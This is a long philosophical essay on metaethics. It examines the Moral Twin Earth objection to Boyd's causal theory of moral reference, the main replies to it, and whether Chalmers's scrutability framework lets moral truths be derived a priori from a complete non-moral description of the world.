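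Horgan and Timmons call the mistake chauvinism, and they compare it to a mistake about the mind. Imagine Martians who have beliefs and desires, but whose full scientific psychology includes some laws that are false of human beings. If the complete psychology of humans defined the word "belief", Martians would have no beliefs, which seems absurd. In their view, Boyd and Brink similarly build the moral theory that humans happen to be heading towards into the meaning of "right". (In 2009 they turned a version of the argument against moral functionalism, which ties the meaning of moral terms to shared moral beliefs.)

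They also think the problem arises on Earth. Putnam's colleague Robert Nozick thought it morally wrong for governments to spend money on welfare or even public schools. If different properties regulated the two men's moral words, they too would have been talking past each other. This example is weaker than the imaginary one because Boyd's mechanisms include teaching and deference across a whole linguistic community, so he could assign both men's words a single referent whatever their personal theories.

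Another version of the argument is modelled on Moore's open question. If competent speakers are told that H2O regulates their use of "water", they will regard the question whether H2O is water as settled, but if they are told that pleasure regulates their use of "good", they will still ask whether pleasure is good. Sayre-McCord (1997), in *'Good' On Twin Earth*, replies that causal theorists never claimed that competence with a word is enough to settle such questions. Their hypothesis about how words get their reference could be true even if competent speakers don't recognise it. This is a fair defence of Boyd, who regarded the theory of reference as empirical, but it does not help anyone who wants to say that speakers know a priori that "good" refers to whatever regulates its use.

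### Whether intuitions about an imagined language are evidence

The claim that the two speakers contradict each other rests on intuition. Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, argues that this intuition has no value as evidence. Linguists rely on competent speakers' judgements about their own language, but here English speakers are judging what a word means in an imaginary language that none of them speaks. This is easy to miss because the Twin word looks like "right". If we call it "R" instead, the question is clearly one of translation.

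Putnam's thought experiment is different because we use a word we understand to say whether XYZ is water. To say whether "R" means the same as "right", we need to know which similarities in use make words from two languages mean the same. Dowell sees no reason why being able to use "right" should give us this knowledge. People who can use the word "elm" generally can't tell what would make a word in an imaginary language mean elm. Small children learn moral words without knowing how to tell whether words from different languages mean the same.

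Horgan and Timmons compared intuitions about meaning to judgements about whether a sentence is grammatical, which are fallible but often very good evidence. The comparison supports Dowell, because people are reliable about grammar in languages they speak. Mark van Roojen has a better answer, which is that translators successfully make judgements that go beyond competence in their own language, so an intuition might be good evidence even if it doesn't come from competence with "right". Hambly (2024), in *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument*, expects Dowell to reply that only trained linguists can translate, and hopes that someone will put the case to trained linguists. Until someone does, Dowell has weakened the argument but not refuted it.

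Dowell also offers naturalists Ruth Millikan's theory of reference as an alternative. A beaver slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers take cover. Most slaps are false alarms, but the practice survives because some coincide with danger, so a slap represents danger. Likewise, a descriptive word refers to whatever it must coincide with to do the job that keeps it in use. A competent speaker needs only some way of tracking the word's referent often enough to communicate. A blind child may recognise water by its taste and feel, in bathtubs and cups, and a sighted child by the look of the sea, though neither method would work everywhere. Dowell finds this modest requirement plausible partly because children learn about ten words a day, often from a single encounter.

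This part of the argument is a problem for two-dimensional semantics. On Jackson's version, competent speakers implicitly know what would make something the referent of their word in any environment. Dowell thinks the facts about language learning make such knowledge very unlikely, for "water" as much as for "right". A naturalist who accepts this can keep a causal theory of reference but must give up the a priori reference-fixing condition. Someone who wants to keep the condition can still use Dowell's narrower point about translation.

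### Disagreement without a common subject

Other replies accept that the two speakers disagree, but deny that they must contradict each other. Copp (2000), in *Milk, honey, and the good life on moral Twin Earth*, concludes that the argument poses no threat to naturalism, although he thinks naturalists have trouble explaining the normativity of moral claims. According to Golub, Copp points out that a causal theorist need not tie concepts so closely to referents. The two peoples might share the concept of rightness even though their words refer to different properties. They could then disagree in attitude, with the Earthling in favour of what Ana did and the Twin Earthling against it.

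David Merli and Copp also distinguish the moral question from the question of what to do, all things considered. The two speakers could each be correct about what their own word refers to and still disagree about whether to break such promises. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell suggest that the dispute is about which concept to use. Two people who agree on every fact about a sparkling wine may still argue about whether to call it champagne, because what they call it matters.

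These proposals explain why the argument over Ana would go on, but they do not give realists the kind of disagreement they want. If Jones says the president is a crook and Smith, in another country, says the president is not, both may be right. Horgan and Timmons (2000), in *Copping out on moral twin earth*, reply that a shared moral concept with two referents would be relativism of this familiar kind. Realists want there to be a single fact about whether Ana acted rightly that one of the speakers has got wrong.

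A visitor to Moral Twin Earth might learn everything about what is right and everything about what is "right" in the local sense. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) points out that she would still have to decide which to consult when she acts. Boyd could accept this, since he already allowed that someone might know all about goodness and be indifferent to it. But then people could discover what their moral words refer to and still have to decide how to act, and for many people answering that question was the point of moral inquiry.

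### Whether different properties regulate the two words

The argument also depends on the assumption that the two peoples could use their words in nearly the same way while different properties regulate them. Väyrynen (2018), in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, holds that Boyd's theory escapes the objection. For Boyd, a property regulates a word only if its causal influence tends to lead speakers to true beliefs about that property. If the inhabitants of both planets condemn cruelty, praise kindness and argue only about hard cases like Ana's, one property may meet this condition on both planets, and at least one people would then have the wrong theory of it.

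Golub, in *Normative reference as a normative question*, sees two limits to this reply. The first is that it works only where there is already a good deal of agreement. Golub describes a community whose moral code is about preserving personal honour and eliminating impurity. Its members use "wrong" to guide their choices and to criticise one another, just as we do, but they condemn very different things. It is hard to believe that their statements are tending towards the truth about the property that regulates our word. Yet Golub thinks we disagree with them about what is wrong.

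The other limit is that we seem to need some idea of which judgements are true before we can identify the regulating property, the one people's judgements are becoming true of. Boyd hoped to avoid this. He thought alien linguists with no moral commitments could work out what "good" refers to by asking which property best explains what people achieve through moral talk. Golub replies that the aliens would have to decide which social results count as achievements. If they rely on their own view of what is worth pursuing, they are making moral judgements, and if they defer to each community's view, the reference of "good" will vary with local opinion.

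### Letting moral theory sort the samples

Sayre-McCord thinks that naturalists should stop trying to keep moral judgement out of the theory of reference. Any two glasses of water have countless things in common. Both may be drinkable, or come from the same bucket. If we discovered that all the water we had ever dealt with was liquid at 60 degrees Fahrenheit, we would not conclude that being liquid at that temperature is what makes it water. We treat being made of H2O as the relevant similarity because we defer to science about which similarities matter for a word like "water".

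Sayre-McCord argues that we defer to moral theory when we use moral words. "Good" refers to the *normatively significant* kind whose instances regulate our use of the word, and the best moral theory determines which kinds are normatively significant. Things that differ greatly in scientific terms can belong to the same moral kind. So "right" may have a single referent even though different natural properties regulate its use on the two planets. To know whether it does, we would also need to know whether people on each planet are responding to actions that really are right.

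This fits the way people treat disputes about justice. Rawlsians, utilitarians and egalitarians use different criteria for calling something just, but we take them to hold rival views about one thing. Sayre-McCord thinks we do so because we see their criteria as different responses to actual cases of justice. He contrasts them with a community that uses "just" for whatever conforms to its existing rules, where neither the rules nor the conduct they permit is even roughly just. Its members would be talking about social approval, so we should not translate their word as "just", though we might object strongly to how they live.

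He also predicts that people who are convinced that goodness is pleasure will be willing to say that a community whose word "good" tracks something else is not talking about goodness. He suspects that those who resist this conclusion also doubt that goodness is pleasure. This prediction could be wrong, because a convinced hedonist may well think that the other community is talking about goodness but has a false theory of it.

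McPherson objected that the problem returns with the phrase "the best moral theory". If the phrase means the outcome of whatever moral philosophers do, different properties might regulate that activity on different planets. If "best" is itself a normative word, the naturalist must explain what it refers to. Golub answers that the relevant theory is the one that is in fact best, whatever either community believes, and that the account can apply to "best" as well as to "good". This answer is circular. The circularity does not make the account false, but it is a problem for a reasoner who knows only non-moral facts. Such a reasoner can find out which natural properties influence the use of "good", but not which of them are normatively significant.

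Sayre-McCord's theory still requires the right properties to regulate a community's use, so it implies that people with the honour code are not talking about what is wrong. Golub's intuition is that they are, and he admits he has little to say to anyone who does not share it. Brink's account, on which people intend to pick out whatever makes actions justifiable to others, does better here because people can have this intention and be hopelessly bad at carrying it out. But the account then needs an explanation of why people with such different practices have an intention with the same moral content as ours.

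Golub's explanation is that a moral concept gets its identity from its practical role. People who use "wrong" to guide their choices and to criticise one another share our concept, whatever they apply it to. He combines this with a hybrid form of expressivism, on which "Genocide is wrong" expresses disapproval of actions that have a certain property, together with the belief that genocide has it. Asking what "wrong" refers to on Moral Twin Earth then amounts to asking which actions are wrong there, and only moral inquiry can answer that. This secures the disagreement with the honour community, but it also removes the link between causal regulation and reference that Boyd relied on. A whole people could be wrong about almost everything their moral words refer to, and no fact about what causes them to use those words as they do would count against that possibility.

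### Reference magnetism

Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson (2016) try to secure a common referent in another way, drawing on David Lewis's idea that some properties are easier to refer to than others because they correspond to real divisions in the world. Hambly follows them in calling such properties elite. In a simplified version of their theory, each candidate property gets one score for how elite it is and another for how many of the sentences speakers accept would be true if the word referred to it. The word refers to the candidate with the highest total.

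With invented numbers, the theory might work like this:

| Candidate for "right" | Fit with Earth use | Fit with Twin use | Eliteness | Total on Earth | Total on Moral Twin Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producing the most happiness | 9 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Keeping to certain duties | 5 | 9 | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Promoting happiness without violating rights | 7 | 7 | 5 | 12 | 12 |

If use alone determined reference, then on Earth the word would refer to producing the most happiness, and on Moral Twin Earth to keeping to certain duties. When eliteness counts too, the word refers on both planets to promoting happiness without violating rights, so the two speakers do contradict each other about Ana. A causal theorist could adopt this idea by letting eliteness help determine which of the properties that partly regulate a word it refers to.

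Whether this works depends on what makes a property elite. Lewis measured eliteness by how short a property's definition is in terms of fundamental physics. The property of producing the most happiness might have an infinitely long definition, since happiness can presumably take endlessly many physical forms, and the same may be true of rival properties. Laura and François Schroeter find it incredible in any case that what we ought to do could depend on how many logical connectives such a definition needs. Dunaway and McPherson therefore leave relative eliteness undefined. They suggest that we recognise elite properties by their place in respectable fields of inquiry, which may include moral theory.

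Hambly answers with a dilemma from Michael Rubin. Moral properties might count as elite because they explain non-moral facts, as when injustice explains why a society is unstable. But very unequal societies are likely to be unjust by both Kantian and utilitarian standards, so a Kantian property could explain unrest on Earth just as well as a utilitarian one explains it on the other planet. This gives us no reason to expect a single elite property. Alternatively, moral properties might count as elite because they explain moral facts, such as the fact that Ana ought to have kept her promise. In that case the best moral theory does much to determine what moral words refer to, as it does for Sayre-McCord, and the account has moved a long way from a causal one.

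### Cases with only one person

Many of these replies are about how two communities can disagree. Sinhababu's *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases* removes one of the communities. An astronaut wakes up after a crash, and an alien nurse tells him that he must have come from one of two nearly identical planets. Aggregate happiness regulates people's moral concepts on C-Earth, while treating others as ends in themselves regulates them on D-Earth. The nurse asks whether it is right to push a man off a bridge if this is the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. The astronaut is sure that it is wrong. She warns him that the crash may have scrambled his moral judgement, and later tells him that his ship came from C-Earth.

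Sinhababu thinks the astronaut should not conclude that it is right to push the man, and this does seem clear. Facts about causal regulation don't settle that question for him, though they would settle questions about water or his friend Ben. If he had said that water is H2O and then learned that XYZ regulates "water" in his community, he would have accepted that water is XYZ. If he had remembered Ben as short and then learned that his use of "Ben" goes back to a tall man, he would have accepted that Ben is tall.

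Dowell's complaint about translation does not apply here, because the astronaut uses his own word to judge an action. He also has no one to disagree with, either in attitude or about which concept to use. Copp and Merli's distinction would allow him to think that pushing the man is right but that he does not care very much about what is right. Sinhababu objects that this gives up the moral belief too quickly. The nurse's news gave the astronaut no reason to change his mind about what is right.

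Sinhababu extends the case to Millikan's theory. Suppose the nurse tells the astronaut which property the word had to coincide with to do the job that kept it in use. He could still reasonably think that his people had inherited a long history of error. Since Millikan's theory agrees with the intuition that XYZ is not water, Sinhababu doubts that Millikan's followers can dismiss the intuition about the bridge. They could reply that agreement in one case does not make intuition reliable. But they would still have to explain why people readily correct their use of "water" and "Ben" when they learn such facts, but not their use of "right".

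A second case concerns the future. Suppose it turned out that properties of gender, class and race had been the strongest influences on moral language across the whole of history, and that the modern concern for everyone's happiness was a brief exception. On the causal theory, Sinhababu argues, sexism and racism would then be right. Boyd could answer that human needs are the more powerful influence, as he did about the divine right of kings. But this is an empirical claim about our history, and the question was what to conclude if it is false. In two-dimensional terms, Sinhababu asks us to consider the grim history as actual. If racism is still wrong on that supposition, the primary intension of "right" does not follow causal regulation. (Tim Henning has replied to the Moral Twin Earth argument from within two-dimensional semantics.)

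Hambly's version turns on a piece of reasoning. Simon moves, without realising it, from Earth to a planet where a different property regulates "ought". He lives there long enough to pick up the local concept alongside his old one. Then he reasons:

1. James did what he ought to do. (Simon is thinking of a new neighbour.)
2. John did what he ought to do. (He is remembering someone on Earth.)
3. So James and John have each done what they ought to do at least once.

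On the causal theory, "ought" changes its meaning between the premises, so Simon commits a fallacy that he could not discover by reflection. Hambly finds it highly plausible that Simon commits no such fallacy. Simon would notice that his new neighbours apply the word differently, but people on Earth often notice this about one another without concluding that they have different concepts. Hambly adapted the case from Paul Boghossian's case about "water", where it is less clear that the reasoning is sound.

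This case does not depend on disagreement either, so the replies that appeal to attitudes or to a choice between concepts do not work against it. Hambly thinks that Dowell's reply also fails, but this is less certain, because the verdict that Simon's two uses of "ought" have the same content is still a judgement about meaning, and one of the uses comes from another community. Sinhababu's astronaut makes no such judgement, so his case is more likely to answer Dowell.

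Hambly acknowledges that reference magnetism bears on Simon's reasoning. If both uses of "ought" refer to the same elite property, his inference is valid. Sayre-McCord's theory can give the same result if both communities are responding to instances of one moral kind. His theory also gives the astronaut a reason to ignore the nurse's news, because the news was about natural properties and didn't settle which of them matter morally. Golub holds that no fact about causes could have settled the astronaut's question.

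### What the surviving replies add to the condition

Each surviving reply changes the condition a property must meet to be the referent of "right", and so changes what someone would need to know to identify it. Boyd's condition, as Väyrynen reads it, requires that moral beliefs become truer of the property over time. A non-moral description of the world includes the whole history of those beliefs, but it does not identify which changes were improvements. With magnetism, the reasoner also needs a ranking of properties by eliteness. A physical description might supply Lewis's ranking, but that seems to be the wrong one for ethics. A ranking based on moral theory would have to come from somewhere other than a physical description.

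Sayre-McCord's addition is the most explicit, since he requires the property to be normatively significant as well as to regulate the word. Golub drops regulation and keeps only the word's practical role and the moral question of which actions are wrong. The description would reveal that role but would not directly answer the question. Only Dowell keeps moral notions out of the causal condition. But on her account the condition is an empirical theory about language, and a speaker can understand "right" without knowing that the theory is true.

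## Can moral truths be derived a priori from a description of the world if moral identities are empirical?

If causal regulation fixes what moral words refer to, despite the objections from Moral Twin Earth, then rightness is a natural property that people can identify only with the help of experience. An ideal reasoner might still be able to work out which acts are right from a description that makes no moral claims, just as it might work out which substance is water from a description that doesn't mention water.

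### The derivation

Let D be a complete non-moral description of the world. The word "right" may occur in D inside quotation marks, in reports of what people say, but D contains no claim that anything is right. For an act A and a property N, the derivation goes like this:

1. If N is the property that regulates our use of "right", then being right is having N.
2. If D, then N is the property that regulates our use of "right".
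3. If D, then A has N.
4. So if D, then A is right.

The first premise is the reference-fixing condition that Boyd's theory suggests, and it should hold whatever N turns out to be. The first two premises together imply "if D, then being right is having N", and adding the third yields the conclusion. Deduction requires no further evidence from experience, so anyone who can know all three premises a priori can know the conclusion a priori.

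Ana promised a dying friend that she would use his money to build him a monument, but she gave it to a children's hospital instead. She does this in two possible worlds, with the same results. In W1, the property of maximising welfare regulates people's use of "right". In W2, the property of complying with certain duties, including the duty to keep promises, regulates it. D1 and D2 are complete non-moral descriptions of W1 and W2.

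A reasoner who supposes D1 can infer that being right is maximising welfare. D1 also implies that Ana could not have produced more welfare by using the money differently, so if D1, then Ana acted rightly. If the reasoner instead supposes D2, she can infer that being right is keeping to the duties and that Ana broke one of them, so if D2, then Ana did not act rightly. The two conditionals are consistent because D1 and D2 cannot both be true.

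| Did Ana act rightly? | W1 as counterfactual | W2 as counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| **W1 as actual** | Yes | Yes |
| **W2 as actual** | No | No |

Each row is constant because "right" is rigid on this theory and Ana does the same thing in both worlds. If W1 is actual, Ana would still have acted rightly even if people had used the word "right" for something else, as they do in W2. So the rightness of her act does not depend on how people talk. The reasoner needs the facts about language only to find out which property the word refers to.

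The diagonal gives the primary intension of "Ana acted rightly", which is true at W1 and false at W2, so the sentence is not a priori. But "if D1, then Ana acted rightly" is true at both worlds considered as actual, at W1 because Ana acted rightly there and at W2 because D1 is false there.

The example assumes that a single property regulates the word "right". Boyd allowed that "good" might refer partly to one balance of human goods and partly to another, and "right" could be divided in the same way between welfare and duty. Chalmers restricts his thesis to determinate truths, but he expects an ideal reasoner to be able to derive that a sentence has no determinate truth value when it has none. From a description of a world where the reference of "right" is divided, the reasoner should conclude that there is no determinate answer about Ana.

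### Two kinds of a priori moral knowledge

Synthetic naturalists deny that anyone can know a moral principle such as "maximising welfare is right" without empirical information. The derivation is consistent with this, because "being right is maximising welfare" is true at W1 and false at W2, so someone who does not know which world she lives in cannot establish it by reflection. The derivation would restore a priori knowledge of a conditional from a full description of the world to a moral conclusion.

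If "maximising welfare is right" were a priori, any description on which Ana maximised welfare would imply a priori that she acted rightly, even without the facts about language in D1. So someone who isn't a synthetic naturalist can also think that moral truths are scrutable. Chalmers may be an example because, according to Donaldson, he suspects that ethics contains synthetic a priori truths, which reflection can establish although they are not true because of their meaning.

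If the first premise is a priori, then so is the claim that an act is right if and only if it has the property that regulates our use of "right". This may look like an analysis of rightness, since its second half contains no moral word outside quotation marks, but it is not a necessary truth. If W1 is actual, then Ana also acts rightly in W2, where her act lacks the property that regulates the word there. We also cannot learn from the claim alone whether welfare or duty matters. Naturalists who deny only that reflection can reveal the nature of rightness can therefore accept the claim, but those who deny any a priori connection between moral and non-moral claims cannot.

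Chalmers uses a broad notion of the a priori, which helps the derivation. Donaldson explains that a claim can count as a priori in this sense even if its only proof is infinitely long, so it does not matter that no human could read D. The claim also need not be certain.

### Chalmers's survey of metaethical views

In chapter 6 of *Constructing the World*, Chalmers argues that moral truths are scrutable without committing himself to a theory of what they are. He considers what would follow from each of the main metaethical views. *Unscrutable Morality* (Hunt 2020) distinguishes five such views.

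| View | Chalmers's verdict |
|---|---|
| Anti-realism: there are no moral truths | There is nothing to derive |
| Relativism: moral claims are true by the standard of a speaker or assessor | Truths about people's standards settle the moral truths |
| Realism with a posteriori identities | Non-moral truths settle the moral truths, including the truth about what regulates our positive moral responses |
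| Sensibility theory: people need certain emotional responses to appreciate moral truths | An ideal reasoner with those responses could derive the moral truths |
| Hardline realism: some moral truths are unknowable even to an ideal reasoner with all the non-moral truths | Scrutability fails, but the view is implausible |

Chalmers's argument about a posteriori identities is a short version of the derivation. He argues that a reasoner who knew all the non-moral truths would know which properties regulate our moral responses, and so could identify the moral properties. This covers the second and third premises but assumes the first, that the property that regulates our responses is the moral property. Critics of causal regulation deny that premise.

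In the survey, scrutability is also compatible with very different views of morality. An anti-realist who thinks there are no moral truths can accept it because, on her view, there is nothing to derive. Deriving moral truths would not prove realism, because, as Chalmers acknowledges, his framework does not easily distinguish moral realism from anti-realist views on which sentences like "helping others is good" still count as true.

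### Disagreement between ideal reasoners

Chalmers thinks the best reason to doubt the scrutability of moral truths is that ideal reasoners who agreed on every non-moral truth might still disagree about morality. In a draft of the chapter, which *Getting Moral Truths from Non-Moral Truths* (2010) quotes, he does not find it obvious whether they could. Perhaps people who disagree about morality always disagree about a non-moral fact, reason badly or use words differently. But if ideal reasoners could disagree, he thinks it natural to conclude that there is no fact about which of them is correct, or that each is correct by her own standard. Either way, no moral truth would be beyond an ideal reasoner's reach. A realist could insist that some moral truths are, but Chalmers objects that the best reason for being a realist is that we seem to have moral knowledge.

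In a 2013 review of the book, Garrett points out that a realist can accept that we have moral knowledge and still deny that it comes from non-moral truths, since we might infer moral truths from other moral truths we already know. Whether this reply works depends on how we know the moral truths we start from. If we know them a priori, an ideal reasoner could know them too and combine them with D. If we know them from experience, D already contains everyone's experiences, and the realist has to explain why the reasoner could not learn from those experiences what we did. Boyd's explanation is that experience teaches people about morality only because they start with roughly true moral beliefs.

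Chalmers had been less optimistic in 2006, in the talk *Moral Relativism and Conceptual Analysis*. He began with three claims that cannot all be true:

- The fundamental truths about the world, none of them moral, imply every truth a priori.
- They do not imply any moral truths a priori (apart from trivial ones).
- There are moral truths.

He supported the second claim with two intuitions. The first is that fully informed people with sufficiently different values could reach different moral conclusions without any of them reasoning badly. The second is that these people would really disagree, provided that their moral words guided action in similar ways, so we cannot explain their different conclusions by saying that they have different concepts.

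These intuitions are evidence against the first premise of the derivation. Imagine that Ida and Tom both live in W1, know D1 and reason flawlessly. Ida cares most about welfare and concludes that Ana acted rightly. Tom cares most about promises and concludes that she did not. If the first premise is a priori, Tom is making the same kind of mistake as someone who knows all the chemistry and geography of Earth and denies that the lakes contain water. If he has made no such mistake, the premise is not a priori. A naturalist cannot reply that Ida and Tom mean different things by "right", because they belong to the same community and the same property regulates their use of the word. She might say that Tom has answered another question, such as what to do, but he would deny it. He is much like Sinhababu's astronaut, who kept his verdict about the man on the bridge after learning what regulated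 his use of the word.

Chalmers's solution in the talk was relativism about both morality and justification. By his own standard, murder is wrong, the fundamental truths imply this a priori, and someone who draws the opposite conclusion from them is not fully rational. To account for the feeling that such a person might still be blameless, he introduced capitalised words for what holds by every standard. In his view, murder is wrong but not Wrong, and someone who denies that it is wrong may be irrational but not Irrational.

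A naturalist who wants objective moral facts gains little from this. Ida could say that D1 implies a priori that Ana acted rightly, Tom could say that it implies the opposite, and each would be correct by their own standard. Someone who reasoned from D1 without any values of their own would have no reason to side with either.

### Whether the reasoner needs emotions

On a sensibility theory, Chalmers's ideal reasoner would need "a big heart as well as a big brain". Hunt argues that even with both she would miss some moral truths. Suppose she uses the Cosmoscope to find out what it was like to be Vlad the Impaler. If she shares his experience completely, she feels his pleasure and none of a decent person's horror. If she keeps her own point of view, she feels horror at Vlad but never learns what it is like to repent of having enjoyed cruelty. She cannot feel all the relevant emotions at once,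 because some exclude each other, as malice and compassion seem to. She may not be able to feel them one after another either, because some experiences permanently change how a person feels about everything else.

Hunt's argument depends on the assumption that some moral truths are available only to someone who feels, or has felt, the right emotion. But a reasoner who understood remorse well enough might infer what a remorseful person would come to know. Hunt also allows that the members of a community might together know all the moral truths. The derivation from causal regulation does not face this problem, because a reasoner could find out what regulates a word's use without feeling anything. Boyd's nonhuman reasoner, who understands goodness but is indifferent to it, could complete every step.

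### What the description has to settle

Hunt's other objection is about which truths the reasoner starts from. Chalmers set out to show that all truths are scrutable from PQTI, a compact base of mainly physical and experiential truths. For morality, he addressed what he called an easier question, whether moral truths are scrutable from *non-moral* truths. These include much more than PQTI, such as truths about what people think and mean, social institutions, what is possible and what it is reasonable to believe.

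Chalmers counts all of these among his hard cases, and Hunt notes that Chalmers handles some of the others in the same way, for example by arguing that truths about language are scrutable from truths that are not about language. If the argument for each hard case relies on the others succeeding, the whole argument may be circular. Hunt concludes that moral truths are obviously scrutable from PQTI only if anti-realism is true and there are no moral truths.

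To establish the second premise of the derivation, the reasoner must first interpret moral talk, which appears in PQTI as sound waves, ink marks and experiences of speaking and listening. She has to work out which sounds are uses of the same word, what the speakers believe, who belongs to the community whose use counts as ours, and who defers to whom. Boyd's condition also requires that what people say with "right" tends to become approximately true of N. To check this, she must already know what the other words in their sentences, such as "Ana" in "Ana acted rightly", refer to.

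The third premise raises similar problems. Whether Ana fulfilled her duties in W2 depends on whether she made a promise, and promises depend on intentions and shared conventions. The reasoner can use truths about experience to work out how much pleasure and pain there is in W1, but if welfare also includes getting what one wants, she also needs to know what people want.

None of this makes the derivation circular if the reasoner can take the steps in a suitable order. She might go from PQTI to what people think, from there to what they mean and which institutions they have, and only then to what is right. The derivation would be circular if one of the earlier steps required a moral truth. Golub points out that alien linguists would have to decide which results of moral talk count as achievements, which suggests that an earlier step might require one.

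So Hunt has shown that the moral case depends on the others, but not that it fails. A naturalist who only wants to know whether moral truths follow from non-moral ones could start from the larger base and leave the other hard cases to Chalmers. But if that base includes truths about what it is reasonable to believe, she will have derived moral truths partly from truths about how people ought to think.

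Even a reasoner who could interpret everyone perfectly would face a difficulty that *Review of David Chalmers's Constructing the World* (deRosset 2015) raises about temperature. Suppose we know a priori that temperature is whatever best plays a certain causal role, which includes causing our sensations of heat. In fluids, the average kinetic energy of the molecules seems to play this role. But imagine that a non-physical "caloric fluid" comes between the molecules and their effects and plays the role better. Temperature would then be caloric fluid. None of the physical and experiential truths is about caloric fluid, so the "that's all" truth has to exclude it.

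On Chalmers's version, the "that's all" truth states that the rest of the base implies every positive truth. A truth is positive if adding something to the world could not make it false. "There are ghosts" is a positive claim, and the rest of the base does not imply it, so the reasoner can conclude that there are no ghosts. But additions to the world can falsify both "temperature is molecular energy" and its denial, since a new substance can change what best plays the temperature role. Neither claim is positive, so the "that's all" truth does not decide between them in this way.

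"The property that regulates our use of 'right'" is a similar description. A non-naturalist might suggest that some property outside the base comes between human welfare and our moral beliefs, and regulates those beliefs better than welfare does. The reasoner has to rule this out before she can accept the second premise. Chalmers replies that PQTI describes a simple world. DeRosset answers that a world with caloric fluid could also be fairly simple, and that the reasoner needs to know that this particular causal connection is simple. He allows that a different "that's all" truth might solve the problem. The problem affects temperature as much as rightness, so it gives no special reason to doubt the moral derivation.

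### Whether the first premise is a priori

The first premise combines two claims. One is that "right", as we use it, refers to being right. Anyone who understands the word and knows how quotation marks work can know this. The other is Boyd's theory of reference, on which a word refers to whatever property regulates its use. Boyd thought this theory was empirical.

This need not ruin the derivation, because it is enough if the reasoner can know a priori that *if D*, then words refer to what regulates their use. D contains everything anyone has ever said, including philosophers' verdicts about Newtonians and Twin Earth, as well as the causes and effects of saying it. If such facts are evidence for a causal theory of reference, the reasoner has all of that evidence. She could suppose D, conclude that the causal theory is true, and continue the derivation.

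The reasoner still needs a way to get from facts about use to facts about reference. Boyd took the fact that Newtonians were talking about mass as evidence for his theory. But if D contains only facts about use, it does not include the fact that Newton's word "mass" referred to mass. She has to judge this herself, using either her understanding of the word "mass" or what she has learned from experience about how words get their reference. In the first case, she relies on the kind of a priori knowledge that Chalmers and Jackson describe. In the second, she relies on her own past experience, so she does not yet know the conditional a priori.

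### The frontloading argument

The frontloading argument, which moves background evidence into the antecedent of the conditional, is Chalmers's general answer to worries of this second kind. It relies on the principle that someone who knows M on the basis of E can also know "if E, then M" without relying on E. Donaldson sets out Chalmers's defence of this principle in four steps. The thinker first suspends judgement about E, and then supposes that E is true. Under this supposition she concludes M, because E supports it. Finally, she drops the supposition and concludes "if E, then M".

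Donaldson illustrates the principle with Aurel, who has never been to Australia but knows from maps and photographs that there is an opera house in Sydney. Let E be *all* of his empirical evidence. The principle implies that Aurel can know "if E, then there is an opera house in Sydney" without relying on E. Since he has no other empirical evidence, he can know this conditional a priori. He cannot be certain of the conditional, because the maps and photographs might be part of an elaborate practical joke.

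The same reasoning applies to Boyd. He thought that the total evidence from psychology, history and other fields supports the claim that goodness is his cluster of human goods. If he was right and the principle is sound, then "if this is the evidence, goodness is the cluster" is justified a priori, although the claim that goodness is the cluster remains empirical. To avoid this conclusion, Boyd would have to reject the principle or deny that his evidence was non-moral. His doubt that there are any significant conceptual truths would not be enough.

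### Moral background knowledge

Heck grants the principle for the sake of argument but objects that the background evidence might include moral claims. Chalmers writes that if a reasoner can know the conditionals from non-moral to moral truths at all, his general arguments give good reason to think she can know them a priori. But suppose a Cosmoscope user concludes that Ana acted rightly only because she already believes that sick children matter more than monuments. Frontloading then gives the conditional "if D, and sick children matter more than monuments, then Ana acted rightly". Someone who denies that moral truths follow a priori from non-moral ones can accept this conditional, because its antecedent contains a moral claim.

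Chalmers needs to show that the moral claim is redundant, so he appeals to the thesis that people can know every knowable ordinary truth on the basis of "core evidence", which consists of introspective evidence about their own experiences and perceptual evidence about qualities such as shape and colour. PQTI plausibly implies all of this evidence. So if core evidence C can replace the moral claim in the reasoning, and D implies C, the reasoner needs only D.

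Heck objects that the argument requires more than this thesis. Knowledge grounded in core evidence might still depend on background knowledge, and that background knowledge might be moral. So Chalmers has to assume that core evidence is enough without any background knowledge. He also has to extend the thesis from ordinary truths to moral ones. Together with a few further assumptions that Chalmers already accepts, the strengthened thesis would imply that all truths are a priori scrutable. Frontloading would then be unnecessary, and nobody who doubted the conclusion would grant the strengthened thesis.

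Chalmers could try to repeat the procedure until no moral background knowledge is left. Heck shows that this may never happen, even if core evidence can support each piece of background knowledge. Let E0 be the claim that suffering matters more than promises to the dead, and E1 the claim that sympathetic, well-informed people are good judges of moral questions. Someone who accepts E1 can support E0 with evidence C0 about what such people say when promises conflict with the relief of suffering. Someone who accepts E0 can support E1 with evidence C1 that these people keep giving the right answer about suffering. Frontloading yields:

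- If C0 and E1, then E0.
- If C1 and E0, then E1.

The two conditionals and the core evidence, C0 and C1, do not together imply either moral claim, because they can all be true when both moral claims are false. The reasoning need not be circular, though, since a person may have come to know each moral claim in some other way. This is much like Boyd's conception of reflective equilibrium.

Heck also considers people who may rely on a habit of inference rather than a background belief. The habit is reliable in our world but would be unreliable in others, and it could be innate or learned from a particular culture. A child who has learned to see an unequal share as unfair makes such an inference without any theory of fairness. Chalmers answers that someone could always replace the habit with an explicit belief, such as "unequal shares are usually unfair", and then move that belief into the antecedent.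 But the belief is moral, and Heck concludes that the defence is circular because Chalmers would have to use the frontloading argument again to show that D implies it.

The derivation could solve this problem by showing *how* D implies the moral background claims. If the first premise is a priori, the reasoner can find out from D which property regulates "right" and then check whether sympathetic people, or children who notice unequal shares, are good at detecting it. But because this solution assumes that the first premise is a priori, frontloading cannot be used to establish that premise for anyone who relies on moral background knowledge. Heck suggests that Chalmers should give up the general argument and show, subject by subject, that the background knowledge is harmless. For ethics, this requires an independent defence of the first premise.

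### Understanding a word and sharing a concept

Such a defence could appeal to what speakers know by understanding "right". Schroeter and Schroeter (2016), in *Semantic Deference versus Semantic Coordination*, explain how Chalmers and Jackson can accommodate cases where reference seems to depend on things a speaker does not know. Putnam could not tell elms from beeches, yet his word "elm" referred to elms because he deferred to experts. Chalmers and Jackson can say that this deference is part of his own criterion for what counts as an elm, roughly *whatever the experts around here count as an elm*. If he had a full description of the world, including its botanists, he could identify the elms without further observation.

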